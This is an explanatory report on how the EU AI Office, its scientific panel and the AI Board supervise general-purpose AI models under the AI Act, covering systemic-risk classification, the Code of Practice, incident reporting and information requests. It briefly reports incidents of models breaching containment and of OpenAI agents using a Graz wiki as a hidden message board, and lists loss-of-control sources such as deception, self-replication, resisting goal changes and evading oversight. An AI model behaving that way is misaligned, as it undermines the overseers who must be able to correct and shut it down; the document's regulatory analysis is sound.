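# The EU AI Office and its scientific panel as monitors of systemic AI risk

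## What are the AI Office, the scientific panel and the AI Board?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and they include the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The Office gets its powers from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send it formal warnings about particular models. An AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, advises the Commission on applying the Act.

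These bodies and their powers are new. The Board first met in September 2024, according to the European Commission. The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, and the Office could not compel a model provider to do anything until 2 August 2026. By 23 November, when the panel first met in person, the Office had its first enforcement actions to report, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

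### AI systems and AI models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is fundamentally a set of market rules. According to Recital 1, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's aims, its purpose is to improve the internal market and widen the use of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

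The rules bind any provider that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, for money or free of charge. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act excludes AI systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

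Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the products and services that people use, and it regulates them according to their purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Systems at the third level pose limited risk, and the rest pose minimal or no risk.

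That scheme doesn't suit AI models well. The same language model can be part of a homework helper, a hiring tool and a customer-service line, so nobody can assign it a risk level by asking what it is for. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, such a model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies can build it into many different products.

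The separate chapter also has a practical purpose. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has its own legal duties, and it can hardly meet them if it knows nothing about that model. The European Commission gives this as a main reason for regulating models, saying that providers must understand their models well enough for downstream firms to integrate them and comply with the law.

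Suppose a small French company sells software that ranks job applicants using an American developer's model. The AI Office supervises the American developer as the provider of the model. A French authority supervises the French company, as the provider of an AI system, and the employer who uses the software. If the American developer sold the ranking software itself, the AI Office would supervise it for both the model and the software, but a national authority would still supervise the employer.

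The model rules still apply when a developer uses its model only in its own products. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system to others or puts it into service. Models used only in internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

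### Who decides and who advises

Only two kinds of body in this structure can take binding decisions about a company: the AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office's decisions are legally the Commission's own. Article 64, as given on the Commission's *Article 64* page, requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI through the Office, and requires member states to facilitate the Office's work. The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act entered into force.

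The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models under Article 88, so no national authority can open its own case against a model provider for breaching them. Supervision of AI systems is split between the AI Office and national authorities. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, changed that split. It gives the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also built the underlying model, with exceptions including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts. It also puts the Office in charge of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

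Everything else goes to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the rules on AI systems. Each member state designates its own under Article 70, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does the job for AI that the EU's institutions use themselves. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act. How well this national enforcement works depends on national governments. When enforcement began, the European Commission observed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that member states still had to ensure that their authorities were properly designated and adequately resourced.

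The other three bodies advise. Article 65 sets up the AI Board, with one representative per member state, each serving a three-year term that can be renewed once. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, a member-state representative chairs the Board, while the Office provides its secretariat, convenes its meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The Office attends the meetings but has no vote. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise writes in *Governance* that the Office has "monitoring and enforcement powers" and that the Board advises and assists.

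The scientific panel is based on Article 68 and a 2025 Commission implementing regulation that sets out its working rules. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission. They advise the AI Office on model risks, on which models to classify as carrying systemic risk and on how to test them, and they help national authorities on request. Unlike the other advisers, the panel can also issue a qualified alert, a reasoned formal warning about a model. An alert can lead the Commission to use its powers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, but the Commission decides whether to use them.

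Article 67 adds an Advisory Forum of stakeholders. The European Commission picked the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do the European standards organisations. The Forum advises the Board and the Commission on the whole Act, while the scientific panel concentrates on general-purpose AI.

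| Body | Legal basis | Members | Role | Can it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Article 64 | Part of the European Commission | Supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and some AI systems | Yes |
| Market surveillance authorities | Article 70 | National authorities in each member state | Enforce the rules on most other AI systems | Yes |
| AI Board | Article 65 | One representative per member state | Advises the Commission and member states | No |
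| Advisory Forum | Article 67 | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia | Advises the Board and the Commission | No |
| Scientific panel | Article 68 | 60 independent experts | Advises the AI Office and national authorities; can send qualified alerts | No |

### What model providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, together with the Commission's enforcement notice, yields four basic duties:

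- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems the information they need;
- put a copyright policy in place;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

These are mostly duties to write things down. The provider must have the technical documentation ready, but only has to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

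Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, and these concern the conduct of the model itself. As RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor set them out, such a provider must also:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
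- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The risk-mitigation duty is the broadest of these. It covers risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use, so a provider cannot limit its assessment to what customers do with the finished product. The provider carries out the assessment itself under the AI Office's supervision, and much of what the Office can know about a model comes initially from the provider's own account.

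### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are brief and don't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and on 1 August 2025 the European Commission and the AI Board confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. According to the Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, and its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

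Signing the Code is voluntary, and the legal duties are the same for companies that sign and those that do not. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can show that it follows the Code's measures. Under *Article 55*, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

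The Code is weaker than a harmonised standard, a technical specification that Europe's standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that complies with such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it doesn't give a company that presumption.

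A second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, is easy to confuse with this one. It covers the marking and labelling of synthetic text, images, audio and video, and does not address systemic risk. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at different times. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, which the AI Office spent helping companies comply, receiving information from them and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its formal powers over model providers, including the power to fine them, began on 2 August 2026.

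A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to make that model comply with the rules. A model released in July 2025 can therefore lawfully lack documents that the same company had to have ready for a model released that September. This gap shrinks as companies retire old models, but WSGR Data Advisor still advises providers to establish which of their models already fall under the rules.

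The amending law of July 2026 did not change these dates, but it postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU will therefore enforce its rules on the most capable models for more than a year before the main requirements apply to many of the products built from them.

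### Gradual loss of human influence

Gradual loss of human influence is a slow decline in people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over work and decisions. Many ordinary products, each working as intended, could together cause this decline even if no single model escapes its developers' control.

The AI Act does not use the phrase. Recital 6 expresses a related aim, that AI should "serve as a tool for people", but recitals only guide how a law is read and impose no duties. The Commission does list a narrower risk, loss of control, among those that providers of the most advanced models must address. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An investigator can look for it in one model at one company, and Articles 53 and 55 suit that search because every duty in them falls on the provider of a particular model.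 A gradual loss of influence would build up across thousands of products and through the choices of the employers, ministries and households that use them, most of which are not model providers.

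## What counts as a systemic risk, and which models carry it?

Article 55 places its heavier duties only on providers whose models carry systemic risk. Article 3 defines that risk, and Articles 51 and 52 determine which models carry it. The definition concerns harm to people and markets, but the main test for a model is how much computing went into its training.

### The definition in Article 3(65)

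Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public security, public health or "the society as a whole". The impact must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer of a model through the companies that build on it to the people who use their products.

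Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Helping a novice carry out a cyber-attack that used to take a team of experts would be a risk specific to such capabilities, but writing spam would not, because much weaker models can do it. The standard rises as the technology advances, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 can be ordinary by 2026.

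The Act doesn't explain how strictly to read "specific". A provider could argue that a risk must arise only from the most capable models, while a regulator could answer that the risk need only grow with capability. The Code of Practice repeats "specific" as an essential condition but lists growth with capability as a further sign of systemic risk, so it doesn't settle the question.

The simpler way for a risk to affect the market is through the model's reach. If thousands of European firms run customer service and payroll on one model, a defective update could disrupt all of them at once. Negative effects can matter even when a model has few users. If a model gave someone workable help in making a pathogen, that single misuse would threaten public health.

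Read literally, the definition covers harm to rights or to society only if the risk also has a significant impact on the EU market. This condition is odd for a risk like election interference, but the Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The condition will probably exclude little in practice, since society-wide harm would usually affect the market too.

The requirement that the impact can spread separates a flaw in a model from a mistake by one of its users. If a developer releases a model whose safeguards are easy to remove, every product built on it may inherit the weakness. A bank that carelessly connects the same model to its customer records may create a serious problem, but the problem stays at that bank.

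### What recital 110 adds

The Act gives examples of systemic risks in its preamble rather than in the definition. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. It also includes harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list is expressly open-ended.

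The recital also lists risks that international work on AI had already identified, including deliberate misuse, help with weapons, offensive hacking, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It separately lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that can control physical systems. The last risk listed is a chain reaction in which one event does considerable damage to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

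A recital can help a court choose between two readings of an unclear phrase, but it cannot override an article. The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) follows the usual approach to interpretation, which considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. A recital mainly provides evidence of context and purpose.

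If a provider argued that interference with an election has no effect on "the society as a whole", the Commission could answer that recital 110 mentions democratic processes. But Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the provider showed that far weaker models could produce the same disinformation just as well, the recital's mention of disinformation would not remove that requirement.

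### Systemic risk in finance and the Digital Services Act

Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act. Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that in finance it means the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's collapse brings down others that depend on it. The AI Act does not require such a cascade. A model that helped one group release a pathogen could pose a systemic risk even if every other model and computer network kept working. The Act's concept is much wider than the financial one because many of the harms it covers come from how a model interacts with society.

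Carey also contrasts the well-documented risks of finance, such as those behind the 2008 crisis, with AI risks that he calls speculative. That contrast has weakened since he wrote. According to the European Commission, by November 2026 the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about actual incidents in which models breached containment.

Carey points out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk" without defining it. The law instead lists risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess, including illegal content and harm to elections. Those rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas a model falls under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules mainly because of its capabilities and secondarily because of its number of users.

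### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two grounds for classifying a model as having systemic risk. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

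Because capabilities are hard to judge directly, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications. In early guidance, the European Commission estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

This threshold is separate from the much lower one that helps to identify general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the lower threshold is 10^23 operations, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model between the two thresholds normally has the basic duties of Article 53 but not the heavier duties of Article 55.

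A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still be in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which meet the condition in Article 51. Nobody presumes that a model below the threshold has these capabilities, so someone has to show it by other means.

### Two worked examples

Developers commonly estimate the computing used to train a language model with a simple formula:

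training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two models from Meta fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
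|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 37% below the line |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the line |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, likewise places Llama 3 70B just under the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

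The formula covers only the main training run. *Recital 111* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release. A model whose main run used slightly less than 10^25 floating-point operations can therefore exceed the threshold once this other computing is added.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

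A developer chooses its model's size and amount of training data in advance, so it can often tell before training begins that the model will cross the threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*), so the two weeks can start before training does. Providers of open-source models must also notify. If the Commission learns of a model it wasn't notified about, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

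The provider can contest the classification in its notification, but it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Those arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a developer with an inefficient training method might submit test results showing that its model performs far below the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

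For a model that does not meet the condition in this way, the Commission can make an individual designation. It then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII together:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computing used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and scalability, its ability to learn new tasks, and the tools it can use;
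- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The Annex thus lets the Commission consider a model that took little computing to train but has become important to European businesses. The Commission has to make an overall assessment, and the Annex sets no weights for the criteria. A provider can later request a reassessment if it gives reasons, but under recital 111, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission only has to take the request into account and "may decide to reassess".

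### Is computing a good proxy for risk?

The main criticism of the threshold is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, which is the Act's concern. As developers find better training methods, they can reach the same capability with fewer operations. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, performed about as well as the leading models of its time on many benchmarks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

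The threshold can also cover models that are no longer close to the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens more models would probably cross it within months. Many of these would be far less capable than the current leaders, so they would not have high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them. Their providers would still have to notify the Commission and argue that the models should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

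Defenders of the threshold reply that training compute is a useful first filter. Epoch AI points to the link between training compute and benchmark performance. A company can also calculate compute before a model exists, whereas capability tests need a trained model and some agreement on which tests matter. Recital 111 calls compute only one of the relevant approximations and says the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks. These arguments justify using compute to decide which companies must contact the regulator, but they are less convincing as reasons to keep the threshold at 10^25.

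The number of models above the threshold is an estimate, because many developers do not publish enough information to calculate training compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as others known to be above the threshold, then estimates their compute. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The AI Office will find it harder to examine each model closely if it must follow hundreds.

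Article 51 already lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026.

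A higher threshold would exclude older and weaker models, but even more models that were trained efficiently, like DeepSeek-V3, could fall below it. The Commission would need capability benchmarks or individual designations to cover those. Raising the threshold while putting off work on the criteria would be a poor choice.

### How the Code of Practice applies the definition

The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four specified risks for every model classed as posing systemic risk, and to search for any other systemic risks that the particular model creates.

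| Specified risk | What the Code covers | Closest match in recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents, including making weapons easier to obtain | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model reliably | Unintended control problems; models that copy themselves or train others |
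| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Disinformation that threatens democratic values |

The Code's list of possible origins of loss of control includes deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking behaviour and the autonomous creation of other AI. An agent that copied itself to an outside server to avoid being switched off would be a clear case of loss of control. It is less clear whether the term covers a society that has come to depend on its models but could still switch them off.

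Several risks in recital 110, including major accidents, discrimination and chain reactions, are not listed separately among the four. They fall under the open-ended search, which begins with the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65): harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on a list of examples that includes concentration of power and damage to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. They must also consider past incidents, what they have learned from monitoring released models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. The panel can therefore influence what companies look for without sending a formal alert.

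Signatories then compare each candidate risk with Appendix 1 of the Code. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six others count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but none of them is a requirement:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only in the most capable models;
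- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond;
- it can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Speed is on this second list, so a slow risk can still be systemic. It may also score highly on other points, such as how hard its effects are to undo.

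Appendix 1 also lists possible sources of risk. They include 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and the ability to evade oversight, and 10 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as lawlessness or collusion with other models. Another 13 sources concern the model's setting, including its access to tools, its number of users and its interactions with other AI systems. The difference between capabilities and propensities matters for testing because a model's ability to deceive its users may not match how often it tries.

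For each risk it identifies, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then estimates likelihood and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the signatory must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

The Code exempts providers of less advanced models from some outside testing. A signatory does not need outside evaluators to test a new model for a given risk if the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an earlier one that already counts as safe for that risk, and there is no other reason to expect more danger. This reduces the effect of an outdated threshold, although the model stays in the class and its provider keeps the underlying legal duties.

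Carey objects that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means. The objection has limited force for the four specified risks, because a signatory cannot decide that cyber offence or loss of control is irrelevant to its model. It is stronger for other risks, because a company that sees no danger to economic security or democratic processes can leave them out of its detailed analysis, and it has a commercial reason to keep its list of risks short. The company makes this choice first, though the Commission can challenge it.

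The four risks have also shaped the work of the scientific panel. At its November 2026 meeting, the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, weapons risks, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", according to the European Commission. The Code's four risks do not include socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology. Including them on the agenda lets the panel examine harms that a test of a single model would miss.

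## How does the AI Office get information from model providers?

The AI Office gets most of what it knows about a model from the company that built it. Providers must send the Office some information without being asked and more when it asks. Customers, employees and national authorities can add what a provider has left out. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to send formal requests for information, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or answers it incorrectly.

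### Technical documentation

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, which according to the European Commission describes a model's architecture, training process, computing resources, energy consumption, and the data used for training, testing and validation. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from keeping it unless their model carries systemic risk.

Providers keep the documentation until the Office asks for it, so the Office first needs a reason to look at a particular model. For the most capable models, that reason is the provider's notification under Article 52. For the rest, the Office depends on public information and tips.

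National authorities can also prompt the AI Office to seek information. Suppose the French authority is investigating software that ranks job applicants and cannot find out how the American developer tested the underlying model. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information, it can send the Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office must then enforce access and, within 30 days, pass on whatever it considers relevant, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. The request also alerts the Office to a problem in a real product.

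The summary of training content is different because providers must publish it. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) quoted an official who said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through this summary. By late August, many developers had still published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

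### Safety frameworks and model reports

Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice send the Office two further documents without being asked. The first is a safety and security framework, the company's general policy on systemic risk. It sets out how the company assesses risks, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous, and who inside the company is responsible. The company sends the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

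The other document, the model report, covers a single model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, which safeguards it has, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office normally receives it by the time the model is released. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the Office's approval before release, so the Office may still be reading the report when people start using the model.

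Together, the two documents let the Office check whether a company follows its own rules. If the company commits in its framework to extra protection against theft for any model that can help with serious cyber-attacks, but its model report describes such a model without that protection, the Office can ask the company why.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has not promised to send these documents. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies in that position to expect more requests for information and to give more detailed answers, Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

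The Commission has promised signatories of the Code "increased trust" and will concentrate on whether they follow it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, concludes that information from outside these companies may matter more as a result. That seems right, because the signatories include most of the companies with the most capable models, and the Office plans to question them less.

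### Serious-incident reports

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The article sets no number of days, but the Code does:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
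| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or its escape by copying itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline is counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. While the incident is unresolved, the provider updates the Office at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A provider that has not signed the Code must decide for itself what "undue delay" means and be ready to defend its interpretation.

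These deadlines are hard for outsiders to check. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The news site The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it in time.

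Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and told providers to be precise about the measures they planned. A prompt report that leaves out those measures would not satisfy the Commission.

The amended Article 75 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems that the Office supervises to report serious incidents to it. The Office promptly forwards the relevant information to the national authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

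### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office also runs three routes for reporting suspected breaches of the Act.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
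| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Suspected breaches involving models, or systems the Office supervises | Yes |

Downstream companies receive documentation from the model's provider and work with the model every day, so they can see when the two don't match. Article 89 gives them a right to complain. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and explain why the company believes the provider has broken them. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company emails the Office a signed form in any official EU language.

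The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. If a complaint leads to fining proceedings, the regulation also gives the complainant the right to comment before the Commission drops the proceedings.

Companies may still hesitate to complain. The Commission promises confidentiality, but it keeps the personal data in a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and the provider can gain access to the file to defend itself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* predicts that this will affect how often companies use the channel. A start-up whose only product runs on one developer's model has reason not to accuse that developer by name.

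Ordinary citizens have no direct way to complain about model providers. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so a researcher who suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests cannot use that form. The Future of Life Institute suggests an indirect route through Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority. That authority can then ask the Commission to use its powers over the provider. The Institute acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed this reading in practice.

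The whistleblower tool predates the enforcement powers. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A secure inbox lets the Office ask a whistleblower follow-up questions without learning the person's identity. Some breaches are visible only to insiders. If a customer notices that a model behaves badly, for example, only an employee is likely to know that the company saw the same behaviour in testing and left it out of the model report.

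### A formal request, step by step

Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from model providers. The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, though the European Commission's *Article 91* page gives no rules for how to conduct one. A dialogue can help the Office find out which documents exist and what the company calls them, so that it requests the right ones.

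The Commission can then request the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category is much broader and could include, for instance, the raw results of a safety test that the company had only summarised in its documentation. However, the Commission cannot ask for a company's secrets unless it needs them to assess compliance. It can also send a request to help the scientific panel, if the panel gives good reasons.

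Every request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information the Commission wants;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Act leaves the length of that period to the Commission.

The provider or its representative must answer the Office's requests for information. Most non-EU providers have to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there, so the Office has someone in Europe to write to. If the provider is a company, the people with legal authority to represent it supply the information. Its lawyers may send the answers, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors in them.

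The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an information request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to comply with information requests, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every infringement it lists.

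That single ceiling removes one incentive to lie, because a company that gives a false answer to conceal a breach risks a fine as large as the one for the breach itself. Carelessness is also punishable, so a company can be fined even if it shows that it never meant to mislead anyone.

### Is a "simple" request binding?

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". The phrase comes from EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission can choose between a simple request and a request by decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it faces a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It must answer a request by decision or face a fine.

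Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, which the provider "shall" answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. On the wording of the Act, then, even a request with "simple" in its title is binding.

Euractiv describes a gentler sequence, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a new one and the company risks a fine only after that. The Commission may well choose to work this way, since it resembles the approach it knows from competition law. Under Article 91, a request must warn of fines for bad answers but need not mention fines for failing to answer. A company could therefore argue that the article's title and the warning led it to think a reply was optional.

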